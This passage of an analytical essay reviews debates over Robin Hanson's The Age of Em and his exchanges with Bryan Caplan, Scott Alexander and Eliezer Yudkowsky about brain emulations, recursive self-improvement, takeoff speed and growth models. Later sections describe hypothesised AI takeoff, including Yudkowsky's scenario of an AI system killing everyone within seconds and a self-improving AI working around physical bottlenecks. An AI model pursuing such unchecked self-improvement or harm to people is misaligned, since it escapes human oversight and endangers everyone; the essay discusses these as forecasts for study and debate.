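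Hanson tried a variant in which technology improves with experience, and it behaves very differently. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising that of computers to match, cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, when only one twenty-fifth of labour's role has shifted from people to computers, no steady growth rate exists and growth accelerates without end. This makes the variant too sensitive to forecast with, and he kept to the version in which technology improves at a fixed rate.

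That version errs in both directions. It holds technological progress constant even when the economy is growing ten times as fast, and Yudkowsky later complained that it leaves out machines that think faster than people. In the other direction, Hanson assumed that new machines are ready as soon as someone pays for them and never wear out, and he did not consider new kinds of job. Assuming instant construction is tolerable when output doubles every 18 months, but it would be a serious simplification for the economy he described in 2016, which doubles every month.

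### The forecasts of The Age of Em

The book applies standard results from economics, physics, psychology and other fields to a world with cheap ems. Hanson outlined his main simplifications to Fitch in a published interview, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. He describes the em economy after it has settled down and assumes strong competition with little regulation. His ems are easy to copy, pause or speed up but hard to alter in other ways. Where he doesn't know why people do something today, such as swearing, he assumes that ems will keep doing it.

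The main forecasts differ a good deal in what supports them:

| Subject | Forecast | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Within about four times the cost of running an em | Theory, given competition and few laws against copying |
| Growth | Output doubles about once a month | Analogy with earlier growth modes, and an assumption about how fast factories can copy themselves |
| Clans | Copies of about 1,000 people earn most wages | Theory for the concentration, assumption for the number |
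| Speed | A typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human | Assumption about hardware costs |
| Cities | Most ems live in a few huge, dense cities | Theory, given virtual meetings |
| Working life | Perhaps 12 hours' work a day, mostly by short-lived copies | Theory about costs, given the assumption that ems accept being ended |
| Values | More religion, hierarchy and industriousness | Analogy with farming societies |

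Hanson argues for fast growth partly by analogy with past speed-ups. His other argument starts from a 3D printer that can make half its own parts in three days. If the remaining parts took as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week, and if they took ten times as long, in about five weeks. But the printer cannot make those parts, and if they took a hundred times as long, it would need ten months. Hanson also cites machine shops and factories, which today take one to three months to produce as much machinery as they contain. This is better evidence, although a factory that copies its machines still needs someone to supply the steel and chips.

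A **clan** is the set of all copies of one person. Because copying is cheap, a company that can copy the best programmer it can find has little use for the thousandth best, so copies of a few people do most of the work. How many clans survive depends on how much talent varies from job to job, and Hanson's estimate rose from around 300 in his 2012 talk to 1,000 in the book. He expects clans to take over some of what families and firms do now, such as lending to members and answering for their debts.

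**Speed.** Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. People take about a tenth of a second to react, so an em a thousand times as fast reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres. Because a signal has to go out and come back, two such ems can hold a virtual meeting without noticeable delay only if their computers are within 15 kilometres of each other. At 16 million times human speed, the limit is about a metre.

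Speed would also change management. The talk describes a firm of 341 people in which every manager has four subordinates, so the top three ranks contain 21 people. One em running 21 times as fast could do all their jobs, which would eliminate most of the meetings they hold to explain things to each other.

**Cities.** Urban economists explain the size of a city as a balance between the benefits of being close to other people and the drawbacks of congestion. Ems who meet virtually don't clog the roads, so Hanson expects their cities to grow much larger, with cooling pipes taking up about half the volume. Fast ems still benefit from being close because signal delays seem longer to them, so this forecast depends on the forecast about em speed.

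An em can make a copy of itself in the morning, give it a task and end it when the task is done. Hanson calls such a copy a spur and thinks spurs would do most of the work, because they would cost a half or a third as much as workers who also need leisure and rest. In the talk he imagines a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The remaining copy remembers working two hours a day, although he and the other copies together spent about 99 percent of their time working.

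Older ems could retire by slowing down. In his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gives the example of an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed. At a thousandth of that speed it would cost 10 cents a year, which is the interest on $10 at 1 percent. The retiree would experience about a week every twenty years and could in principle go on forever.

**Values.** Hanson believes that as industry made people rich, they drifted from the stricter values of farmers back towards those of foragers. Since ems would be poor, he expects them to drift back towards farmer values. He also argues that religious people tend to be more productive workers. The writer Calum Chace objected that religion has been in retreat outside the United States. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson replies by pointing to the evidence about individuals that he cited and asking for contrary citations. One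 of his readers noted that the most productive societies are among the least religious. Religious workers may be more productive than others in the same country even if more religious countries are less productive, and Hanson gives no reason to think the em economy would follow the pattern within countries rather than the one between them.

In 2012 Hanson sorted his forecasts by how much they assume. His forecasts of larger organisations and more specialised work assume only that the future is big and rich. Those of rapid growth and falling wages also assume machines that can do most human jobs and that factories can make quickly. Only the details of daily life depend on ems in particular, because only ems would remember being human, fall in love and gossip. If engineers build capable AI long before anyone emulates a brain, as now seems likely, the forecasts for wages and growth still apply,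 but there would be no ems for the forecasts about clans, retirement and religion to apply to.

### Who gets copied

The most important objection in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, by Hanson's George Mason colleague Bryan Caplan, is that Hanson often assumes ems will do what people usually do because they are copies of people. But Hanson also expects companies to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Choosing a thousand people out of eight billion means choosing one in eight million, and the average worker is a poor guide to someone chosen that carefully. Caplan thinks buyers would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life who serve without complaint. Ems like that would not form clans or care about status.

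Hanson agrees that competition would select the most productive minds, but disagrees that they would be docile. The most productive people he knows are not docile, and none of the many productivity studies he read for the book suggested that docile workers do best in modern jobs.

Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about whether threats would motivate ems. Hanson said research on motivating workers shows that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical labour. Caplan replied, in a post that shares the book's title, *The Age of Em*, that this research covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. Caplan also argued from the economics of information that a slave owner who sets very high quotas without knowing what each slave can do will punish many who were trying their best, which wastes labour. Owners of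 ems would know almost exactly what each copy can do, so he concluded that threats would work better on ems than they ever did on people.

The bomb is a single case, and Hanson notes that slaves have rarely been known for outstanding work. His wage forecast also implies that owners would gain little from slavery. The most an owner can gain by enslaving a worker is the difference between her wage and the cost of keeping her, which is very small if competition has already pushed em wages close to running costs. This weakens the motive for slavery but doesn't settle which personalities companies would copy.

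In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson then asked how he would rank if a large sample of tenured social scientists had received the same task. Each would apply simple, widely accepted theories to a world of ems and make as many forecasts as those theories support. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that Hanson would rank at about the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts. He wrote that everything depends on who gets copied, which no standard theory covers. If companies copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, he argued, at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's forecast would be wrong.

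Hanson judged his forecasts by whether they followed from accepted theory, while Caplan judged them by what he himself expected to happen. Caplan is right that no accepted theory predicts which people companies would copy. But Hanson lists several forecasts that hardly depend on who is copied, including low wages from fast copying, the effect of congestion on cities, signal delays, short-lived copies and cheap training. Docile ems might make short-lived copies even more common.

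Caplan also rejects the growth forecast, for reasons unrelated to personality. He sees hundreds of possible bottlenecks, from zoning laws to raw materials, and argues that any job ems do badly would have to wait for slow humans. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate, and he considers one-in-a-million odds of monthly doubling generous. Hanson answers that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry. Caplan replies that monthly doubling means overcoming a new and larger set of obstacles every month. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says that output will never double even in a year.

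Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate is too confident, since world growth has sped up dramatically before and economists cannot claim they would have predicted it. Still, he is right that the burden of proof is on Hanson. For the economy to double its output every month, nearly every supplier has to do the same, but Hanson's evidence comes from printers and machine shops.

### Five pages drawn at random

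Hanson doubted that so many of his forecasts could depend on docility and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology and published his comments as *Hanson's Predictions*. Hanson responded in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, where he counted 23 quoted passages. He set aside four that Caplan had misread, could not judge or disputed only over the meaning of a word. Sorted by page, his count looks like this:

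| Page | Subject | Caplan accepts | Caplan rejects | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Innovation and growth | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 216 | Cities | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 241 | Clans and labour markets | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 304 | Identity | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 336 | The position of humans | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Caplan accepted (p. 189) that firms could copy good teams and displace weaker rivals, and that competition would speed up growth, though he took "much faster" to mean a few percentage points a year. He rejected the claim that most innovation would come in small steps, because a workforce copied from a few people would be so uniform. Hanson had cited studies showing that small steps dominated in the past, and could not see why uniformity would reverse this. Caplan also doubted that products would become less varied or that crowding into cities means anything for software.

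The dispute about cities continued on page 216. Caplan said that telecommuting had done little to change cities and that virtual beings would have less reason to live near each other. Hanson replied that virtual meetings would be almost as good as real ones at short distances, that fast ems would notice delays across a city, and that perhaps a fifth of ems would do physical work. Caplan also asked why computer viruses would not plague ems as germs plague us. Hanson answered that engineers can prove some operating systems secure. Such proofs cover the core of a system, but a city of ems would run far more software than that.

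On page 241, Hanson describes how large clans supply workers to large markets and comfort members after upsetting events. Caplan thought robot-like ems would belong to their owners' teams and be upset only by doing a bad job. He made the same objection four times on page 304, where Hanson discusses how ems would think of themselves, settle disagreements and excuse themselves from social duties when they can't claim to be ill. Hanson replied to all of these objections that no productive worker he knew fitted the description, and he asked Caplan to name some.

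On page 336, Caplan agreed that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. He thought humans could live as comfortable retirees if ems were docile, but he expected human-like ems to seize humans' property. Hanson predicted that the human share of wealth would gradually shrink, while Caplan said that humans would own everything, including the ems.

After the exercise, Caplan lowered his estimate of how much was wrong from 90 percent to 80 percent. Hanson counted 12 rejections among 19 passages, or 63 percent. Six of the 12 came from the idea that ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure would be 31 percent. Hanson's count slightly favors him, because Caplan's verdict on three of the seven passages he accepted was "Very vague, but ok". Leaving those three out gives 12 rejections among 16, or 75 percent, which is close to Caplan's revised estimate.

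These percentages measure how often one economist agreed with another about a world neither can observe, so they don't measure accuracy. The test did show that half the disagreements came from a single premise, and that those disagreements were concentrated on the pages about social life.

### Is the forecast strange enough?

Scott Alexander liked the book and, according to Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em*, accepted nearly everything in it that follows from the premise. His main complaint is that Hanson's ems are too human. He argues that employers who can edit brains would remove whatever distracts from work, and ems would become parts of a machine, unable to fall in love. Hanson replies that much of what looks like waste is useful, because workers who take breaks get more done and workers whose minds wander notice problems that nobody was looking for.

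The dispute stems from the assumption that ems are hard to alter, which Hanson needs in order to apply what psychologists know about people. Alexander notes that companies could try edits on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong from a backup, which would be an excellent way to learn how to alter brains. An em economy might therefore make ems easy to alter, which would remove the basis for predicting how that economy would behave.

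Alexander also criticizes Hanson's assumptions about efficiency. Hanson often assumes that stronger competition will lead ems to adopt the best institutions, including the prediction markets he has promoted for years. In 1900 the engineer John Watkins used much the same reasoning to predict, wrongly, that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, developing this point in Washington Monthly, doubts that competition quickly finds the most efficient arrangement. He says that firms today come to resemble each other at least as often because of politics, or because they prefer to imitate similar firms, as because they have discovered something that works. Following the philosopher Ernest Gellner, he thinks social scientists can identify the forces that limit a society's options, even though they can't make specific predictions.

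Farrell contrasts Hanson's book with the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which whoever controls the technology of copying minds also uses it to reshape and break them, which creates vast hierarchies of exploitation. Farrell writes that Rajaniemi's way of thinking generates complexities, while Hanson's breaks them down. Hanson takes wages, cities, law and marriage one at a time and applies the standard theory of each. But a society's strangeness may come from how these features affect one another. Twenty features form 190 pairs. Economists tested their theory of each feature while the other nineteen stayed roughly as they are now, so it may fail when all twenty change together.

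Hanson connects some of his forecasts, as when the speed of emulated minds determines the size of their cities. But his default rule, that present practices continue unless he has a reason to think otherwise, works best when one thing changes at a time. Farrell's objection is harder to turn into a rival forecast, because a novelist can show that hierarchy might overwhelm the market without saying how likely that is.

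### A long chain of likely steps

Even without these criticisms, a detailed forecast can be improbable when each of its assumptions is likely. The em economy requires, among other things, that brain emulation is possible, that it arrives before cheap human-level AI, that governments allow copying, that many owners compete, that minds stay hard to alter, and that productive people agree to have short-lived copies. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent.

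Each added detail might have a 90 percent chance of being right if the six conditions hold. Assuming for simplicity that the details are independent, the whole forecast has a 3 percent chance of being correct with twenty details, and about a one in two thousand chance with sixty. Someone who reads the chapters in order and accepts each step could easily miss how far the odds have fallen.

Fitch reports that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at under one in a thousand. In his book, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent without assuming that they hold. If the analysis were useful only when those assumptions hold, the two figures would be consistent with about a one in three chance that they do.

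The low odds of the whole picture being right make the sixty details look less reliable than they are. If the six conditions hold, about 54 of the details should turn out right, and a mistaken forecast about swearing doesn't affect the forecast about wages. But a failure in any of the six conditions can undermine many forecasts at once, so Caplan's question about who gets copied is a more serious objection than his doubts about product variety.

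It also explains why Hanson claims only to do better than the alternatives. Imagine ten points at which the future could go one of three ways, with chances of 50, 25 and 25 percent. A forecaster who picks the most likely option every time has about one chance in a thousand of being right throughout, compared with about one in a million for someone who always picks one of the others. Even the best available forecast is therefore almost certainly wrong somewhere. But the future is about ten times as likely to differ from that forecast at exactly one point as to match it completely, and a reader who had prepared for the forecast would be well prepared for most of those futures.

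However, beating the alternatives can be a low bar. The book says Watkins did a good job of describing life a century ahead, but Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Hanson sets a higher bar, since he wants to outdo other academics who apply the same theories to the same scenario. But he asked his critics only to imagine that comparison, so Caplan's 20th percentile is a ranking against forecasts nobody had written.

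## The case that human economies say little about self-improving minds

Caplan and Hanson were arguing about copied humans, but Yudkowsky thought an economy of such copies left out most of what matters about machine intelligence. Economists' measurements all come from a world in which nobody could improve a human brain, so farmers, clerks and chip designers had much the same kind of brain. If an AI system can use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, he argued, something that stayed fixed throughout economic history will start to change, and the old trends may not last.

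### Likeness and causes

In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In the posts that open Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Hanson asks why a small AI team should be able to take over the world by improving itself when Engelbart's team came nowhere near it. Hanson argues that Engelbart's team fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

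In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a computer mouse with a self-improving AI, and he looked for the source of the disagreement. He saw an abstraction as a boundary that someone draws around things they expect to behave alike. Hanson had used the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky thought this grouping nearly settled the argument in advance.

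He therefore wanted to know how people choose their boundaries. Someone may expect Socrates to die of hemlock because other humans who drank it died. A chemist who had never seen anyone drink it could reach the same conclusion from knowing how coniine, the poison in hemlock, acts on the junctions between nerves and muscles. Both are right about Socrates, but they would disagree about a lifelike robot, which looks like the people who died and yet has no such junctions.

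Yudkowsky found causal reasoning even in Hanson's hammer example, where the features that mattered for packing a toolbox were volume and mass. A thin ten-foot pin has little volume but won't fit. Anyone who hears this immediately adds shape to the list, because they can picture trying to pack the pin.

Hanson answered that people always make sense of new things with abstractions drawn from old ones. One reader thought the hemlock example unfair because it compares what a five-year-old might say with what a graduate might say. Another asked how much either man knew about the mechanics of what he was forecasting. This is the harder objection for Yudkowsky to answer, because chemists understand coniine, the poison in hemlock, far better than anyone in 2008 understood self-improving minds. A third reader remarked that Yudkowsky's own favourite category, the "optimization process", is just as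 broad as Hanson's. It includes both natural selection and human engineering.

### When the cause of a trend changes

Yudkowsky didn't think he knew enough to make precise forecasts. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he argues that the right forecasting method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has flown it because they know precisely how each part behaves. People planning an ordinary project are usually too optimistic about the details, so they do better to ask how long similar projects took, a method psychologists call the outside view. When something is new and its causes have changed, Yudkowsky thinks both methods fail and the best anyone can do is reason roughly from causes. That might justify saying "things should speed up here" but not "the doubling time should halve".

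Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the trend far past the point at which $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. But human engineers produced that trend, and their neurons ran at the same speed throughout. In 2008 Yudkowsky did not object to extending the trend to 2015. Extending it past the arrival of superintelligence means assuming that the speed at which engineers think makes no difference.

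Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers the extreme case of minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and as much thinking as fits between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It would be very odd if they still needed eighteen months to design a better chip.

He finds support for this in economics. The Phillips curve describes a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which held while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Fed accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded that forecasts of a new policy should rest on things the policy doesn't alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists call such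 things invariant. By the same reasoning, a trend that depends on how fast researchers think will not be invariant when their speed changes.

The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust the old trend, but it doesn't supply a new one. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says faster, larger and better-designed minds all push growth upwards, so Hanson's estimates must be too low, but he doesn't say by how much. Hanson wasn't very confident in his own series of growth modes either. When Yudkowsky asked him about it, he put the chance that the series wouldn't continue at between a quarter and a half.

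A reader of *The Weak Inside View* raised a problem with the chip example. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, so engineers, whose brains haven't changed, have needed more and more help from computers just to keep Moore's law going. The historical trend therefore shows what growing effort achieved, and constant effort would have achieved less.

Yudkowsky also complains that people who take the outside view cannot agree on which past events to use. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, while Hanson chose farming and industry. Someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky thinks people who disagree about causes can check each proposed cause against evidence, but he sees no comparable way to settle which events count as similar.

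### What history leaves open

A theory may fit history well and still deserve little trust, because other theories fit it equally well. Yudkowsky makes this argument in "Underconstrained Abstractions", another post in Hanson and Yudkowsky. Readers had referred him to research on endogenous growth, in which economists try to explain technological progress instead of taking it as given. In one influential account, people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, the number of possible combinations of N ideas is

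N × (N − 1) × (N − 2) ÷ 6

A thousand ideas make about 166 million combinations of three. Nobody could try them all, so progress depends on how many people are trying. Yudkowsky pointed out that the theory uses only this last step. Economic data may support the claim that there are more ideas than people to exploit them, but they cannot show whether new ideas come from combining three existing ones.

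Suppose humanity has a thousand ideas and can test 10,000 combinations a year, ignoring any new ideas that could be combined in turn. If ideas combine in pairs, there are 499,500 to try, enough for fifty years. Economists with twenty years of data could not tell whether ideas combine in pairs or threes, because neither would have run out. If machines could test a million combinations a year, they would run out of pairs in six months, but threes would last 166 years. The forecast for machines therefore depends on whether ideas combine in pairs or threes, which made no difference to the human economy.

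Moore's law is similarly ambiguous. The same data fit the view that chip progress depends on the passage of time, on rising investment in research and factories, or on how much thinking researchers have done. These three views give the same forecast as long as the researchers are human.

Hanson asked whether he should conclude that growth economics was useless, or that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good even though nobody had vetted them as growth economists had vetted theirs. Yudkowsky replied that endogenous growth theory might be fine for its own purposes, but that these didn't include working out what happens when research becomes much cheaper. He also asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard equation before it no longer counted as vetted.

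The most important assumption in Hanson's growth model, that a machine worker can perfectly replace a human one, had never been tested. But the lack of testing was at least as serious a problem for Yudkowsky, because many theories of self-improvement fit the history of life and technology, and he had no long research literature to help him choose among them.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

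*Sustained Strong Recursion*, which Yudkowsky posted in December 2008, explains his main reason for expecting growth to change shape. In its example, a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he kept reinvesting the interest, his wealth would grow exponentially.

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart was like the man who bought one bond, because his tools helped his team a little but not enough to make the next tools come much faster. Yudkowsky also guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would only cut the doubling time of chips from eighteen months to about seventeen.

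He then imagines that the engineers are emulations running on the chips they design. Each doubling still takes eighteen months of their own time. But once the chips are twice as fast, so are the engineers, and they finish the next doubling in nine calendar months.

| Doubling | Engineers' speed | Calendar months needed | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 2× | 9 | 27 |
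| 3rd | 4× | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4th | 8× | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| 10th | 512× | 0.035 (about a day) | 35.96 |

The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 ÷ (1 − ½) = 36 months

Each doubling uses up half of the time that was left before month 36, so infinitely many of them fit in.

Yudkowsky also writes this as a differential equation. Let t be calendar time and y the time the researchers have experienced. In suitable units, computer speed is e^y. Because the researchers experience time at the speed of their computers,

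dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at t = C. Here the engineers speed up continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, so this happens after about 26 months instead of 36.

Yudkowsky doesn't believe in the infinite speed, and he calls the scenario wholly unrealistic. He means it to show how feedback can change the shape of a curve. The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of researchers' time. It also assumes that factories, robots and instruments speed up as much as thinking does. The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

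| Assumption | First five doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes the same research time | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3, 1.1 | Infinite speed at month 36 |
| Each takes 50 percent more research than the last | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6, 5.7 | Infinite speed at month 72 |
| Each takes twice as much research as the last | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | Steady doubling every 18 months |
| Each includes 3 months of factory work that nobody can speed up | 18, 10.5, 6.8, 4.9, 3.9 | Doubling time falls towards 3 months |

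If each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, progress slows despite the feedback. The factory case ends in fast but steady growth, much like Hanson's forecast. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about the feedback and still disagree about the outcome if they differ on how much of the work must happen at a fixed speed.

Yudkowsky supposes that chip technology gets stuck while researchers look for a breakthrough that would take ten years to find at human speed. If they already think 256 times as fast as we do, they will find it in two weeks. But this only works for delays that thinking or equally fast robots can resolve, and not, for example, for a furnace that takes three months to build.

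Software can be improved without waiting for new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems that do AI research could cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of hardware. Sceptics expect progress to depend on designing and making more hardware.

Hanson called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest growth models include. He also denied that feedback is unusual. A larger population produces more inventions, and cheaper transport creates larger markets, which can support more specialised transport. Loops like these have been common in economic history but have rarely led to explosive growth.

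In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson imagines a company seeking a million dollars from investors. The company has tried many models of demand for its product. In about half of them demand hardly grows, and in the rest the company soon makes billions. Hanson argues that investors should be unimpressed, because very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions. Yudkowsky replies that Microsoft and Google did succeed, so no general law prevents such success. He agrees that most AI systems would not take off. For example, a compiler, which translates code for a computer to run, can be used to speed itself up, but only once.

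Hanson is right that models with an explosion in them are easy to find and are little evidence that one will happen. But the investors in his argument rely on the record of ordinary companies, and Yudkowsky's argument is that the first self-improving AI may not belong in that group.

### Speed against numbers

Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have followed the same course if computers had been able to run a human-level researcher at normal speed since 1970. Hanson pointed to his 1998 growth model as an early and crude attempt to answer such questions, but Yudkowsky objected that workers in the model became cheaper but not faster.

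Hanson defended treating labour as a single quantity as the standard way to begin. Yudkowsky answered that extra workers are no substitute for extra time. Nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and software managers know that a hundred times as many programmers cannot do a hundred times as much work in a year.

For example, suppose a research project consists of ten experiments. Each takes a year, and researchers need its results to design the next one. With a hundred times as many researchers, the project still takes ten years, although they could run other projects alongside it. Researchers who are a hundred times as fast would finish in five weeks if their equipment kept up. If each experiment included a month in the laboratory that nobody could shorten, the project would take them about eleven months.

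Yudkowsky added that someone with a hundred times the computing power can choose between more researchers, faster ones or a mixture. They would choose whatever worked best, so they must gain at least as much as they would from speeding everyone up a hundredfold. Hanson then accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in the research sector.

One reader defended treating labour as a single quantity when modelling the economy as a whole. Extra workers can raise total output even when they can't finish any one task sooner, just as nine women can have nine babies in nine months, and more output is usually useful. This is a good reason to use a single quantity when forecasting the output of accountants or plumbers, but a poor one for research, which Yudkowsky's forecast mainly depends on, because each research result often depends on the last.

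By 2013 Yudkowsky had extended the argument into a ranking:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

He thinks that larger or faster brains are worth more than additional ones, and that better-designed brains are worth most of all. No number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human. He expects that a laboratory would gain more from one researcher with a brain several times the normal size than from several ordinary researchers. He admits there is little data on this, because nobody can hire such a person.

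Hanson read a draft and replied that every model leaves out important things, so leaving something out doesn't mean the modeler considers it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that leaving out larger, faster and better-designed brains had predictably made Hanson's forecast too low.

### What the arrival of humans can show

Hanson conceded that some observers before humans existed might have lacked the evidence to foresee human intelligence. This matters because human intelligence has changed the Earth more than most things a forecaster could have predicted by studying earlier animals.

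But Yudkowsky's method might not have worked either. In another post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he goes back further, to the first molecule that copied itself. He says nobody could have predicted it by extending earlier trends, and that a forecaster would have needed a detailed causal model of something entirely new. He admits he probably wouldn't have predicted it himself. His example is good evidence that forecasters can miss the most important event in history, whichever method they use.

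Yudkowsky also uses human evolution as evidence of how hard it is to improve a mind. If each improvement were much harder than the last, each should have taken evolution much longer. But getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. He infers that natural selection, which cannot plan, kept improving brains at a good rate under roughly constant selection pressure. Minds that improve themselves would put more effort into each round of improvement, so he expects them to progress faster and faster.

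Hanson replied that a factor of four was far too small to rule out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky discusses another possible explanation for human success in his 2013 paper. Humans may have benefited from a single change that let them accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next. Such a gain happens only once, and AI systems trained on human writing may already have much of it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a third explanation in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at human work because evolution never selected them for usefulness. Companies do select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects each generation to be somewhat more useful than the last, without a sudden jump. Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected humans for making handaxes and outwitting each other, not for building nuclear power stations, yet the resulting brain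 turned out to be good for almost everything. He concludes that a small change in design can add many abilities at once.

Both explanations fit the single case we have. Christiano may be right about typical progress and Yudkowsky about the possibility of an exception.

Yudkowsky now expects little from economic statistics, as their conversation also shows. Christiano had predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI system killed everyone within seconds. He said weaker systems would change little because regulation and bureaucracy would hold them up. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't help much when other steps take most of the time.

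If Yudkowsky is right, growth figures will give no warning of superintelligence. Normal growth also cannot count against his view, because his forecast and the most conventional one predict the same growth until the last moment. The four-year doubling of output that Christiano predicts would count against Yudkowsky's view.

### How much evidence the growth claims need

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper reduces the dispute to a single number by comparing an AI system with a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom leads on average to k more such neutrons. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if it is above one. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The team could control this growth because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, which slowed it down.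 If none had arrived late, the same k would have doubled the number every tenth of a second.

Fermi could plan for this because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky says nobody understands thinking well enough to make a similar calculation for AI. He still hopes to find out roughly whether k is below one, slightly above it or far above it. He thinks k was a little above one for the human economy and that a self-improving AI could push it much higher.

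In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who believe in an intelligence explosion haven't supported their assumptions about growth. He grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence. He mainly criticizes the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, but several of his arguments also apply to Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such growth so improbable at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it believable.

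Yudkowsky disagrees about which takeoff speeds are improbable. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he supposes that an AI needs some unknown number of consecutive computing steps to take off. At two billion steps a second, 10^15 steps would take about a week and 10^19 would take more than a century, but the range between them is narrow on a logarithmic scale. He therefore expects the takeoff time to fall outside this range, and says this prediction sounds startling only because humans are used to human timescales.

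He rightly calls this version of the argument naive. AI systems depend on researchers, power stations and chip factories, which take much longer than a week but much less than a century to train or build. A forecaster who knows this has good reason to expect something in the middle.

Thorstad then gives several reasons why growth might slow. One is that good ideas get harder to find, like fish in a pond after people have caught the easy ones, and cleverer researchers would face the same problem. He cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of research on computer chips between 1971 and 2014. Spread over some 21 doublings, that fall means each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last. Including this increase in Yudkowsky's sum of shrinking doubling times delays infinite speed only from month 36 to month 42.

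Bottlenecks are a much better objection. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Thorstad says mining, factory construction and power generation are hard to speed up a thousandfold. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around an obstacle. It might improve its software first, or rent existing computers. This may well be possible for some bottlenecks, but he would have to show it for every one that matters.

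Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements at tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Intelligence is difficult to measure because it has no natural unit. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A player who gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but their odds of beating the player they were at the start rise exponentially. Ratings also depend on software. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

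Thorstad makes a strong case against assuming that growth will continue until machines are as far above us as we are above mice. But he says some weaker economic versions of the singularity hypothesis deserve serious consideration. An AI that improved itself tenfold in a year and then stopped improving would not be a singularity by his definition, but it could still make a forecast based on the human economy badly wrong.

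### A dispute about parameters

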